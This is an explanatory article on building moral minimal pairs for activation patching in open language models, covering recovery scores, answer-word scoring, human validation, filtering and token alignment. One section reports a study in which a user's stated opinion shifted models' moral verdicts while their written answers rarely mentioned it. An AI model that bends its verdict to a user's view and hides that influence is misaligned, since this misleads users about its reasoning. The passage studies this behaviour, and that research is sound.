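# Designing counterfactual moral scenario pairs for activation patching and attribution

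## Activation patching and the moral verdict it is meant to locate

Activation patching is a method for finding which internal parts of a neural network a given answer depends on. A researcher runs a language model on two similar prompts, copies one internal value from the first run into the second, and measures how far the second answer moves towards the first. The method is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention or causal mediation analysis. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a model does from the computation inside it. Patching requires full access to that computation, so researchers mostly use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

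Some researchers have recently applied activation patching to moral judgment. They write two scenarios that differ in a few words and call for opposite verdicts (a moral minimal pair), then patch between them to learn at which layers and which words of the prompt the verdict forms. The model's answers cannot settle this, because a model that condemns both theft and bad manners could give the same answers whether it used the same internal parts for both or different ones. Most of this work consists of preprints and workshop papers on fairly small models, and its conclusions depend heavily on how the researchers wrote the pairs.

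### The parts of a transformer

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers called the embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers (34 in Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google). Each layer adds its output to the existing vector for each token. The resulting vector is called the residual stream at that token, or the hidden state.

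Attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks do the adding. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP block transforms the vector at each token separately. Information therefore moves between tokens only through attention heads, and only from earlier tokens to later ones.

At the last token of the prompt, the final position, the model converts the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a fixed formula turns them into probabilities for the next word. In most of this research a "verdict" is a preference among next words, and nothing more than that. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, use pairs such as this one:

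- Comforting a crying child at the playground is morally
- Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally

The first prompt is the acceptable version and the second is the unacceptable one. They differ only in the edited tokens, which come from "Comforting" and "Mocking". Both contain the frame "is morally", the fixed text that invites a judgment. To calculate the verdict score, Liga and colleagues add up the probabilities of 14 approving words ("acceptable", "justified", "right", "good" and so on) and subtract those of 14 condemning words. The behavioural gap is the acceptable version's score minus the unacceptable version's. *Decoded but Unused* (2026), a preliminary and anonymous workshop submission, instead calculates a score by prompting for a Yes or a No and subtracting one logit from the other. Neither score measures what the model would write if it could explain its answer.

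### One patch, step by step

Suppose the verdict score is the logit of "right" minus the logit of "wrong". The numbers below are invented.

1. Run the model on the "Comforting" prompt and store its internal vectors. This is the source run. Its score is +2.0, so the model favours "right".
2. Run the model on the "Mocking" prompt. This is the receiving run, and its score is −1.5.
3. Run the "Mocking" prompt again, but stop at one chosen place, say the residual stream at "morally" after layer 16. Overwrite the vector there with the stored one from the source run, and let the remaining layers compute as usual.
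4. Read the score again. It is now +0.6.

The patch has moved the score by 2.1, out of a whole difference of 3.5 between the two runs. The ratio is the recovery:

recovery = (patched score − receiving score) / (source score − receiving score)

= (0.6 − (−1.5)) / (2.0 − (−1.5)) = 2.1 / 3.5 = 0.6

The patched score and the recovery are both 0.6 only by coincidence. A recovery of 0 means that the patch left the score unchanged, and a recovery of 1 means that this single vector was enough to give the "Mocking" prompt the score of the "Comforting" prompt. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) normalises logit differences in this way, and *Decoded but Unused* uses the same formula. Values usually fall between 0 and 1, but some attention heads work against the answer the model ends up giving, and copying their output yields a negative recovery.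 The recoveries of separate components do not have to sum to 1, because each patch leaves all the other components in place, where they can compensate for the change or interfere with it.

The copying can also go the other way, from "Mocking" into "Comforting". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the two directions are not interchangeable. Take a hypothetical model that approves only when two heads both signal kindness. Copying one head's output from the "Comforting" run into the "Mocking" run changes nothing, because the other head still signals cruelty, but copying one head's output in the opposite direction removes the approval. Only the second experiment would find the heads. If either head alone were enough for approval, only the first would.

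Recovery can differ greatly between the two patching directions, so a figure quoted without its direction is hard to interpret. *Decoded but Unused* took a hundred moral dilemmas from two works of fiction, each told once sympathetically and once in a condemning tone, and patched the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-3-4B at the final position of layer 20. Copying from the condemning run into the sympathetic one recovered 0.885 of the difference, while the reverse recovered 0.521. Both figures come from the 83 dilemmas on which the two runs differed enough for the ratio to be stable. The paper's explanation is that this model already tends to condemn, so one patch reinforces that tendency and the other opposes it. This is plausible, but the paper does not test it separately.

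### The layer-by-token map

A single patch tests a single place. To search the model, researchers repeat the patch at every layer and every token and lay the recoveries out as a grid. With ten tokens and 34 layers that takes 340 patched runs for each pair, which is why some of them estimate the effects from a gradient instead (attribution patching). Here is what such a map might look like for the playground pair in a model of 24 layers, again with invented values and with some neighbouring tokens patched together:

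| Place of the patch | Before layer 1 | After layer 6 | After layer 12 | After layer 16 | After layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comforting / Mocking | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| a crying child | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| at the playground | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| is | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| morally | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Recovery must be 1 at two corners of this grid for any pair of prompts, whether or not they concern morality. Before the first layer, the prompts differ only at the edited tokens, so copying the vectors there turns one prompt into the other. After the last layer, the model's answer depends only on the final position, so copying the vector there also copies the answer. The cells between these corners show how long the difference stays at the edited tokens, where it goes next, and at what depth it reaches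 the final position.

Real maps have roughly this shape. Liga and colleagues patched the residual stream layer by layer in 14 open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. Patching the edited tokens recovered at least half of the behavioural gap until about a quarter of the way through the layers (21 to 27% of the depth). Patching the final position first recovered half at a median of 67% of the depth. Between those depths, in a typical model, neither patch recovered half, presumably because the difference was spread over the words in the middle. When the prompt ended in "is" without "morally", the final position first recovered half earlier, at 53%. The apparent location therefore shifted by about a seventh of the network's depth because of a single word that was identical in both versions of the pair.

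The same pattern appears outside morality. *For What Reason?* (2026) patched activations in a LLaMA model between sentences joined by "so" and sentences joined by "yet", a change that switches the correct continuation between "able" and "unable". Patching attention had an effect at the connective in early to middle layers, and at the final token in later layers. Copying a whole layer's output at the final token left the answer fairly stable in the lower layers and flipped it around layer 15. The paper interprets this to mean that the earlier layers encode the local relation between the clauses, and that the middle layers integrate the meaning of the sentence before the model answers. Researchers use the same reasoning to argue where a moral verdict forms. They find the layer at which patching the final position starts to change the answer, and claim that the verdict forms at that layer or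 in the layers around it.

The patch supports only the first step of that inference, that by layer 15 the final position holds enough of the difference to change the answer. It does not show that layer 15 computed the difference, because a vector in the residual stream contains everything that all the earlier layers have added, and its recovery is therefore cumulative. *Decoded but Unused* reports a recovery of 0.885 for the vector that enters layer 20, but only 0.135 when the researchers copied just what the layer's attention heads add, and 0.223 for its MLP block. Most of the recovery attributed to layer 20 therefore came from earlier layers.

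Patching single components avoids the running total, but the results can still mislead. In the models of Liga and colleagues, copying the output of the first MLP block at every token recovers 70 to 80% of the gap. Their explanation is that this block carries the identity of the edited word, and the model can't judge mocking later without first registering the word "Mocking". The high recovery is therefore poor evidence that the moral verdict forms in the first layer.

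### The pair defines the question

If a component produces the same output in both runs, copying that output from one run into the other changes nothing. Patching can therefore find only components whose activity differs between the two prompts, and it misses any others that the answer depends on.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", which a model completes with Germany and America. Patching between them finds the parts of the model that distinguish Merkel from Biden. It does not find the parts that represent that the sentence is about a political leader, or those that make the answer a country, because these are active in both runs. The model still needs them to complete either sentence properly.

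Changing the second prompt changes what comes into view. Heimersheim and Nanda start from "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with Rome. Patch from the same words in Italian, and the experiment locates where the model holds the language of the text. Patch from "The Louvre is in", and it locates the handling of the landmark. With "in the city of" against "in the country of", it locates the choice of which fact to recall. The model and the sentence to be explained are the same in all of these experiments, and each gives a different map. (Some researchers make the second run by adding random noise to the embeddings, and then no second sentence exists to fix the question in this way.)

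In the playground pair, both prompts contain a crying child. A component that only detects that the victim is a child would have the same activation in both runs, so patching would not identify it, even if the model's verdict against the mockery depends mainly on it. Finding that component requires another pair, perhaps one in which the victim is a child in one prompt and a heckler in the other.

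The same problem applies to the frame, the wording around the phrase being judged. Liga and colleagues found that when a phrase is followed only by "is", their 28 answer words together receive just 2 to 3% of the next-word probability. On an earlier set of moral pairs, where the prompt began with two example judgments and ended with "is morally", the share was between 53 and 92%, depending on the model. Some part of the model makes evaluative words likely in response to that wording. If it responds equally to "Comforting" and "Mocking", patching between them will not find it, even though there would hardly be a verdict to measure without it.

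The two runs can also use the same prompt and differ only in the model's training. Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied the Knobe effect, people's tendency to call a side effect intentional more readily when it is bad than when it is good. On a scale from 0 to 10, the fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B rated bad side effects 1.60 points more intentional than good ones, against 0.24 points in the pretrained version. The preprint reports the same kind of increase in Mistral and Gemma models. The researchers then investigated what fine-tuning had changed by giving both versions of a model the same scenario and copying the residual stream from the pretrained version into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time.

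They conclude that the bias sits in middle to late layers and that patching one critical layer is enough to remove it. The effect of the single-layer patch is an experimental result, but the claim about location needs some caution because the latest layers in this sweep are also uninformative. The later the patched layer, the more of the final answer comes from the pretrained model, which hardly showed the bias to begin with.

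The two scenarios in a pair may also differ in ways their author did not intend. "Comforting" and "Mocking" differ in moral standing, but "comforting" is also the more pleasant word, whatever it describes. A patch copies both differences together. The playground pair could therefore produce a map in which the effect shifts cleanly from the first word to the last, even if the model only sorted pleasant words from unpleasant ones.

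## What counts as flipping a moral verdict

When researchers write that an edit flips a moral verdict, they can mean any of three things: people judge the two versions differently, the model's verdict score changes sign, or the score only shifts, for instance from strong to weak approval. A change of sign means that the model favours approving words after one version and condemning words after the other. Patching requires only a shift in the score, because recovery compares the effect of a patch with the behavioural gap, which can be large even when both scores are positive. A claim about where a moral verdict reverses also requires that people judge the versions differently and that the score changes sign.

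A pair can pass one of these tests and fail another. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, reworded 30 short moral scenarios and compared people's ratings with those of GPT-4o-mini. In one scenario someone cuts off a local elder's beard "to shame him", and in the reworded version "to shave him". People's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, where negative numbers mean immoral, while the model's rating only moved from −3.90 to −3.82. GPT-4o-mini's parameters are not public, so outsiders can't patch it, but if an open model answered like this, a patching experiment would have almost no change in rating to explain. People's ratings didn't cleanly reverse either, since a mean of 0.48 is close to neutral and, with a standard deviation of 2.26, quite a few people probably still disapproved.

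Conversely, the answer can change sign while the verdict on the act stays the same. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) presents 14 ethical scenarios with the statement "They should" or "They should not", followed by the same action. A consistent model that agrees with the first statement has to disagree with the second, so a score defined as the logit of Yes minus the logit of No changes sign because the verdict is constant. *OMIT the Action* (2026) has a subtler case. In one version, a friend is waiting for permission to put down an injured deer, and the question is whether to let the friend proceed. In the other, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether to stop the friend. Anyone who favours euthanasia answers yes to the first question and no to the second. Patching between such prompts would mostly show where the model processes the question.

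A model's moral preference often seems to shift without changing sign. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, added details to moral dilemmas and measured how often 22 models then chose the action that breaks a moral rule. Most of the shifts were between 5 and 15 percentage points. In the unaltered dilemmas, the median probability of breaking the rule was below 50% for 19 of the 22 models, and it tended to be lower for newer models. A model that goes from 20% to 30% still usually keeps the rule. Sauter and Schirmer therefore use a separate measure, the flip rate, for decisions that cross 50%.

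### What the edit changes

An edit can change the facts of the act, the wording of the scenario, or a hint about the right answer. Any of these changes can move the score, but patching locates something different in each case.

Liga and Yu (2025), in *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?*, mostly edited the facts. They paired "Lying to save lives is morally" with "Lying to save face is morally", and stealing to save lives with stealing for personal gain. These edits change the purpose of the act but not the act itself, so the word "lying" alone cannot determine the verdict. Another pair, helping others and harming others, changes the act. Pairs can also differ in consent (reading a friend's diary with or without her permission) or timing (warning hikers before or after a storm).

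Changing the victim often alters only the strength of the verdict. Liga and colleagues compared pairs about the same risk to someone else and to oneself, such as leaving your child's seatbelt unfastened or your own. The behavioural gap was larger for the risk to others in 11 of 28 combinations of model and frame, and smaller in none. Both omissions are bad, so editing one into the other changes the verdict only in degree.

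Liga and Yu report results on 284 pairs, but that number overstates the variety of their material. They started from a set of seed contrasts like the ones above, replaced "morally" with "ethically" or inserted "is generally", added "In general," or "From an ethical standpoint," at the front, and removed duplicates. One seed can yield six or more pairs, since each of two wordings can appear with either opening phrase or with neither. They don't give the number of seeds. Each paraphrase counts the model's treatment of "save face" again, so a percentage of 284 looks more precise than it is. Randomly splitting the pairs into one half for finding components and another for testing them would not help much, because the same contrast would turn up in both halves. A researcher can avoid both problems by counting results by seed and keeping all the pairs from one seed in the same half. Liga and colleagues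 went further in their later study and excluded any phrase that shared half or more of its content words with another pair.

In their 2025 study, Liga and Yu also use "flip" for a shift that need not change the verdict. They steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct by adding a small vector at the final position, rather than copying activations, and measured the change in the logit margin between permissive and restrictive words. Steering five neurons in each of two late layers flipped all 284 pairs by their count, but they count any shift of more than 0.039 logits as a flip. A shift of that size changes the odds between the two kinds of word by about 4%. They also count 253 of the 284 prompts as permissive before any steering, so a push towards permissive words could have turned at most 31 of them from condemnation to approval.

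Models' moral ratings change even when the facts of a scenario stay fixed and only the telling changes. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that compassion raises acceptability ratings more than other positive emotions do, while anger and disgust lower them strongly. Such edits are hard to keep free of factual content. The paper suggests that models infer from a narrator's relief that the narrator expected bad consequences, and so knew that the act was wrong. If so, adding relief gives the model new evidence about the act.

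The direction of these effects is also hard to predict. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) describes a story that originally ended with the narrator asking whether they were at fault. An edit meant to clear the narrator ended the story with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead. Three of the four models went from blaming nobody to blaming the narrator. An author who labelled the edited version "acceptable" without running the models would have had the pair backwards. Patching between two tellings, as *Decoded but Unused* did with its sympathetic and condemning versions, locates where the model responds to how the story is told. A change in the act itself may or may not be processed in the same place.

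Adding a user's opinion to the prompt can change a model's verdict without changing the scenario or its wording. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (*Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, 2026) used posts from Scruples, a collection of real-life conflicts with verdicts from an online community, and asked two open models whether the author of each post was in the wrong. In half of the prompts, they added one sentence before the question: "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think." Agreement with the community fell from 76.2% to 72.6% in Gemma-4-E4B and from 72.3% to 62.5% in a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters. The number of changed answers was probably larger than the drop in agreement, because the suggestion pushed the models towards the community's verdict when the community did blame the author.

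Few of the written answers mentioned the suggestion (at least 4 of 500 for Gemma and 113 of 500 for DeepSeek), and Im and colleagues used patching to find where it affected the answer. The added sentence makes the prompts unequal in length, so they matched positions in the question and the response instead. Copying the vectors at the question and at filler tokens such as line breaks and punctuation recovered 16.2% of the difference in next-word probabilities in Gemma and 19.3% in DeepSeek. This is some evidence about how a user's opinion reaches the answer, but very little about the model's view of the conflict itself, because the story comes before the suggestion and so its vectors are identical in the two runs.

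### Checking the pairs with people

Liga and Yu decided which way a verdict should go by having the model under study complete one of the two prompts, then classifying the completion with a small language model or a word list. They did not ask anyone to judge the pairs. The expected direction therefore came partly from the model they were studying.

Liga and colleagues replaced this with human ratings. They wrote 282 candidate pairs, all of which had passed mechanical checks such as equal token counts, and gave 242 of them to five annotators fluent in English. They had written 89 of the 242 to differ in a moral standard. The other 153 were controls, of which 113 differed in a non-moral standard such as etiquette or prudence and 40 in how good a thing or situation is. The annotators did not know that the pairs had categories or what the study expected, and they saw no model output.

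For each pair they answered which version was better and how much worse the other was. They also said whether the phrases judged anyone's conduct and, if so, rated from 0 to 3 how far the difference was a moral matter and how far it was one of prudence, etiquette, aesthetics or evidence. The researchers had fixed the retention rule beforehand. A moral pair stayed if it met these conditions:

- At least four of the five annotators chose the intended better version.
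- At least four saw the difference as mainly moral.
- The median moral rating was 2 or higher.
- No more than two annotators flagged the pair as unclear, and everyone answered the deciding questions.

Control pairs needed the same agreement on their own category and a median moral rating of at most 1. The rule was met by 227 pairs: 80 of the 89 moral pairs, 107 of the 113 pairs with another standard, and all 40 descriptive pairs.

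The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.977 for which version is better and 0.335 for how much worse the other version is. For which standard is at stake, it was 0.738, or 0.851 when the standards were grouped into moral, non-moral and none. All 15 rejected pairs failed on the standard and none on the direction. People agreed almost completely about the direction of these contrasts but little about their size, so severity ratings provide only a rough way to match pairs.

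The ratings don't show that the two versions call for opposite verdicts, because the annotators compared the versions with each other and weren't asked whether the better one was acceptable in itself. This makes no difference for comforting and mocking a crying child, but it could matter for "Stealing medicine for a dying child", which is surely better than stealing for profit but which some people would still call wrong. Showing the two versions of a scenario to different people would settle the question. Sauter and Schirmer did this for 20 of their scenarios in a survey of 132 people.

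### Turning the answer into a number

The choice of answer words affects the result. If each side has only one word, such as "right" and "wrong", a model that shifts from "wrong" to "unacceptable" appears to condemn the act less when only its wording has changed. Liga and colleagues reduce this problem by pooling 14 approving and 14 condemning words. But pooling also adds words with other uses. "Fine", "great" and "poor" can describe many things besides conduct, and "sensible" and "foolish" fit prudence better than morality.

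Tokenisation can also make a word list unreliable. In the earlier search that located their attention heads, the researchers used ten words on each side and read only the first token of each, without removing duplicates. If two condemning words begin with the same token, that token counts twice, and it may also begin many unrelated words. All 28 words in the later lists are single tokens in the study's three tokenisers.

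Researchers then combine the probabilities in one of these ways, where A is the set of approving words and C the set of condemning ones:

- Probability difference: P(A) − P(C)
- Log-odds: log P(A) − log P(C)
- Logit difference: logit("right") − logit("wrong"), for single words

The last two measures are equal when each side has only one word. A model turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by a common sum, which cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from the other. The measures can differ when each side has a list of words. Averaging the logits of 14 words gives a rare word such as "impermissible" as much weight as "wrong", whereas the log-odds of the summed probabilities depend mostly on the words that the model is likely to produce. Papers do not use the names consistently. For example, *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) uses "logit difference" for pooled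 log-odds over eight tokens, including "Acceptable", "Yes", "Unacceptable" and "No".

Some invented values show how far the scores can diverge:

| Case | P(A) | P(C) | Probability difference | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The frame asks for a verdict | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.1 |
| The frame does not ask for one | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 1.1 |
| Near-certain condemnation | 0.01 | 0.99 | −0.98 | −4.6 |
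| Still more certain condemnation | 0.001 | 0.999 | −0.998 | −6.9 |

In the first two rows, the model gives approving words three times the probability of disapproving words, but the probability difference is 40 times smaller in the second row because most of the probability goes to other words. A researcher who relied on this difference could conclude that the model has hardly any moral preference without the word "morally". The log-odds are 1.1 in both rows, so they don't show that the model would almost never produce any of these words in the second. The other 98% of the probability may even include the verdict. After "Mocking a crying child at the playground is", a likely next word is "not", as in "not acceptable" or "not funny", and neither list includes it.

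The last two rows show that, near certainty, the probability difference barely changes while the log-odds fall by 2.3. *Rule vs. Consequence* uses log-odds for this reason, since "Acceptable" had a probability below 0.1 on 59% of its test items. However, a patch can then produce a large effect by making a very unlikely word ten times less likely, which no reader of the model's answers would notice.

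It is better to use a prompt that makes the answer words likely, where possible. Liga and colleagues began their prompts with two sentences, one saying that a sunny day at the beach is good and the other that a flat tyre on the highway is bad. In Llama-3.2-1B, on frames without "morally", these sentences raised the probability of evaluative words from 2–16% to 31–63%. They also put "good" and "bad" into the prompt, which encourages a verdict, so the researchers repeated their main tests without these sentences and used log-odds where the answer words were rare. Reporting P(A) + P(C) next to the score would let readers see whether the answer words were rare.

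A score of zero is not automatically neutral under any of these formulas. "Good" may be a more common word than "bad" after "is", which would make the score positive for almost anything. A constant bias like this cancels out in the behavioural gap, but it can still decide the sign of a single score. Researchers should therefore score a phrase that is neither good nor bad in the same frame before claiming that the model's verdict reverses.

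### Which pairs to keep

Most studies drop pairs whose two versions get nearly the same score from the model. This is almost unavoidable because recovery is the change in score from a patch divided by the gap between the two versions' scores. If a patch moves the score by 0.01 for reasons unrelated to the verdict, recovery is a negligible 0.02 when the gap is 0.5, but 5 when the gap is 0.002. A few pairs with gaps that small can dominate an average.

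Liga and colleagues keep a pair for a given model and frame if the gap is at least 0.02 in probability. A logit-based score needs a threshold in logits. A strict one might be 2, which means that the odds of approval differ between the versions by a factor of about 7. Converting between the two kinds of threshold requires knowing the probabilities. If the answer words hold all the probability and approval rises from 50% to 51%, the gap is 0.02 in probability and 0.04 in log-odds. If approval rises from 0.1% to 1.1%, the gap is again 0.02 in probability but 2.4 in log-odds. Neither threshold requires a change of sign. The probability threshold would keep both pairs, while the 2-logit threshold would keep only the second, in which disapproval is nearly certain for both versions.

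With this threshold, the results describe only cases in which the model already distinguishes the two versions. In the study by Liga and colleagues, between 57 and 80 of the 80 validated moral pairs passed, depending on the model and frame, so in the worst case the threshold removed more than a quarter of them. Because the gap is signed, the threshold also removes pairs on which the model clearly prefers the worse version. Someone concerned with safety may most want to understand those errors, but they are missing from a map based on the remaining pairs. The threshold also makes models harder to compare, since each model is tested on its own selection of pairs.

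These problems are a reason to report how many pairs were excluded for each model and to repeat the analysis at another cut-off, but not to keep every pair. Liga and colleagues repeated their analysis this way, and the main comparison of their moral and non-moral pairs stayed within the margin they had set in advance. For pairs that fail the threshold, researchers can still report the raw change in score after a patch, which involves no division. Pairs that go the wrong way are best analysed separately, because averaging them with the others would cancel real effects.

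### Existing datasets as raw material

Several large moral datasets exist, but hardly any contain ready-made pairs for patching. ETHICS is a benchmark of scenarios labelled by whether people find the conduct acceptable. Liga and colleagues took 400 one-sentence scenarios from it, such as "I trained my enormous dog to shake hands with people" and "I smothered the crying baby in my arms". These suit the researchers' experiments, which remove a component and compare the average scores of the two classes. Patching would require a partner for each sentence. "I soothed the crying baby in my arms" is an obvious partner for the second example, but one for the first is harder to find.

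Each story in *Moral Stories* (Emelin et al., 2021) has one situation and one intention, followed by an action that respects a social norm and an action that violates it. The two actions are separate sentences that may share few words, so one would have to rewrite them until they differed only in a word or a short phrase. One would also have to leave out the consequences that follow each action, because they differ too and would add a second edit.

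Contextual MoralChoice, the dataset of Sauter and Schirmer, looks closest to what patching needs. It builds on MoralChoice, an older set of dilemmas with two possible actions each. Using GPT-4o and manual review, they produced up to three variations of each of 302 dilemmas:

- 269 spell out the benefit of breaking the rule.
- 138 describe the suffering more vividly.
- 178 replace a stranger with someone close, for instance "hostages" with "your family".

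The last group is the most useful because it changes a fact of the case, often by changing only a few words. The vivid descriptions add text and change only how the case is told. The stated benefits also add text without changing the facts, since the dilemma usually implies them already.

Even the relational variations are not moral minimal pairs yet. Sauter and Schirmer chose dilemmas from the ambiguous part of MoralChoice, so people have no clear verdict to reverse, and in their survey this change moved human choices by only 12 percentage points on average. The models also choose between two actions, and the score comes from 60 sampled answers to each scenario. For patching, a researcher would have to turn each dilemma into a single act to judge, pick edits strong enough to clearly change people's verdict, and read the model's verdict from its next word. *OMIT the Action* rewrote the same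 source into action and omission versions, which keep both outcomes but swap which one follows from doing nothing. These pairs are useful for studying a bias towards inaction, but a model's answer can change between them without its verdict on the outcome changing.

Ripa and Davies (2026) built *CounterMoral* to test methods for editing a model's moral judgments. It is less suitable for patching than its name suggests, because each of its roughly 1,200 items holds the act fixed and changes the judgment. For example, "Confessing to a mistake" demonstrates "accountability" in one version and "self-incrimination" in the other. This gives two possible answers to one prompt, whereas patching needs two prompts. The acts are short phrases in the right grammatical form, and one could write a second act for each.

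The set of 30 rewordings by Schröder and colleagues is smaller but more directly usable. The rewordings differ from the original scenarios by as little as one letter, and both versions already have human ratings. Some are too absurd to be very useful, such as one in which a man keeps his wife from leaving earth and meeting aliens. Others change the rating without reversing it. For example, people disapproved less of taking a wounded combatant's hand to gain information than of breaking it, but they still disapproved. For each of the remaining pairs, a researcher would have to check that the open model under study rates the two versions differently, which GPT-4o-mini failed to do for the pair about the elder's beard.

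## Keeping length and token positions the same

If the two versions of a scenario differ in length, the pair can be unusable for token-by-token patching even when it reverses both the human verdict and the model's. Patching code finds a vector by its layer and its position in the prompt, so the vector at the fifth token of one run replaces the vector at the fifth token of the other. This makes sense only if the fifth token has the same role in both prompts, but an extra token near the beginning of one prompt shifts every later token by one position.

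Two phrases with the same number of words can have different numbers of tokens. Each family of models has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and it may keep one word whole and split another of similar length. Liga and colleagues report that in the Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 tokenizers, "logically" and "socially" are one token each but "ethically" is two ("eth" and "ically"). Capitalization can also change the number of tokens. When the researchers put "Morally speaking," in front of their phrases, the first word of each phrase lost its capital, which changed the length of one version in 15 of 282 pairs that had previously matched. A pair can also match in one model family and not in another, so researchers have to check it with the tokenizer of every model they use.

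### A misaligned pair, token by token

The original set that Liga and colleagues used to search for attention heads included "Lying to save innocent lives is morally" and "Lying to save your public face is morally". If each word is one token, the first prompt has seven tokens and the second has eight. The patching code aligned the two prompts from the left, stopped at the end of the shorter one, and copied from the acceptable version into the unacceptable one:

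| Position | Token in the receiving run | Token whose vector it receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lying | Lying |
| 2 | to | to |
| 3 | save | save |
| 4 | your | innocent |
| 5 | public | lives |
| 6 | face | is |
| 7 | is | morally |
| 8 | morally | none |

"Face" receives the vector of "is", and "is" receives the vector of "morally". The real final position keeps its own vector.

Copying the whole residual stream at these seven positions before the first layer turns the receiving prompt into "Lying to save innocent lives is morally morally". Copying it after the last layer doesn't change the prediction, which is read from the untouched eighth position, so recovery is 0. When the prompts are correctly aligned, copying every position gives a recovery of 1 at any layer, so this is a quick test of the code.

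Copying in the opposite direction causes a different error. The seven-token prompt receives the first seven vectors of the longer prompt, so its final position gets the vector of "is" and the model completes "Lying to save your public face is". Without "morally", the model assigns much less probability to the answer words.

### A false finding from token counts

Of the 73 original moral pairs, 26 or 27 had versions of unequal length, depending on the tokenizer. Liga and colleagues had also run path patching on these pairs, a variant of activation patching that Heimersheim and Nanda describe as letting a patch affect only one chosen later component. The results seemed to fall into "flat" profiles, where the effect was the same whichever layer the activation came from, and "layered" profiles, where it changed with the layer. Between 77 and 84% of the profiles were flat, and instruction tuning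 left this proportion unchanged. These results could easily have been taken as evidence that models process moral contrasts in two ways, and that both persist after further training.

The researchers then compared the profiles with the token counts. In all 665 combinations of model and pair, the profile was layered if the unacceptable version had more tokens and flat otherwise. The copying procedure probably explains this. If the receiving prompt is no longer than the source prompt, the patch overwrites every position, so the result is the same whichever layer the copying starts from. If the receiving prompt is longer, its final position keeps a vector that already contains information from the original prompt. The later the patch, the more of this information the vector contains, so the result varies with the layer.

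Instruction tuning made no difference because the base and tuned versions of a model share a tokenizer. Replication across models repeated the same error, so it was not evidence that the result was correct.

One result held despite the misalignment. For each model, the researchers had picked the head whose effect differed most between moral pairs and control pairs about the quality of things. They then compared the head's share of the total effect (its absolute effect divided by the sum over all heads) on the two kinds of pairs. The share was significantly larger on moral pairs in 11 of 14 models with all pairs included, and in 12 of 14 with only pairs of equal length. A ranking of heads can apparently still hold when some pairs are misaligned, but a claim about layers or tokens depends directly on the alignment.

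### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to discard pairs of unequal length. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) does this in its study of how models handle damaged prompts. It also excludes two kinds of damage, dropout and distractors, from its patching experiments because they change the token count. For moral scenarios, the same rule would exclude any edit that only adds a mitigating fact.

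Rewriting saves more of the material. Without "public", the second lying prompt has seven words, like the first. Liga and Yu's version, with "save lives" and "save face", has only one slot to fill. One-slot templates make it easy to control length across a dataset. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025), a study of how Gemma-2 2B picks up a task from examples in its prompt, treats equal token counts as an important constraint and applies it to every example input and output. Controlling length this way reduces variety. Tokenizers tend to split rare words, so an author who needs a word that is one token under three tokenizers may end up writing about theft instead of embezzlement. The results may also hold only for the template's sentence pattern.

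Padding the shorter version can change more than its length. "Lying to save many innocent lives is morally" has the required eight words, but it also raises the number of lives at stake. Words with less content, such as "really" or "just", change the tone. Special padding tokens have no meaning for a reader, but they can still affect the model. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) inserts them within each segment of its prompts to equalise the lengths, notes that this may change the predicted answer, and discards samples whose absolute logit difference exceeds 5 after padding. A difference of 5 logits corresponds to odds of about 148 to 1, so the filter still allows large changes. Anyone who pads should at least score the prompt with and without the padding and report the difference.

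Another option is to leave the texts unchanged and align them from the right. In the lying pair, this matches "is" with "is" and "morally" with "morally", but it also matches "save" with "your" and leaves the "Lying" at the start of the longer prompt unmatched. A better method is to align the shared opening from the left and the shared ending from the right, and to treat the words in between as one block. Even then the match is imperfect, because the vector of "is" comes from the sixth position of one prompt and is patched into the seventh position of the other.

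Prompts with a fixed layout can be aligned section by section, even when their lengths differ. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses prompts divided by headings such as SITUATION, TASK and ACTION. It matches the headings and maps the positions between them proportionally, so a stretch of four tokens would map onto the first, third, fifth and seventh tokens of a stretch of seven. This keeps each vector in the right part of the prompt but doesn't pair up individual words. That may be enough for a question about whole sections.

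Patching only the final position avoids the problem, since every prompt has one, but it misses computation at earlier tokens, which can account for most of the effect. Liga and colleagues replaced the output of the ten heads from their search with its average, which removes the prompt-specific information those heads contribute. On moral pairs ending in "morally", this removed a median of 23% of the behavioural gap when done at every position except the first, and 7% when done only at the final position.

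Researchers can also report results for spans of tokens instead of single tokens. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how models count letters, groups positions into those before, at and after the edited word. For moral pairs, the natural groups are the edited tokens, the rest of the scenario and the frame.

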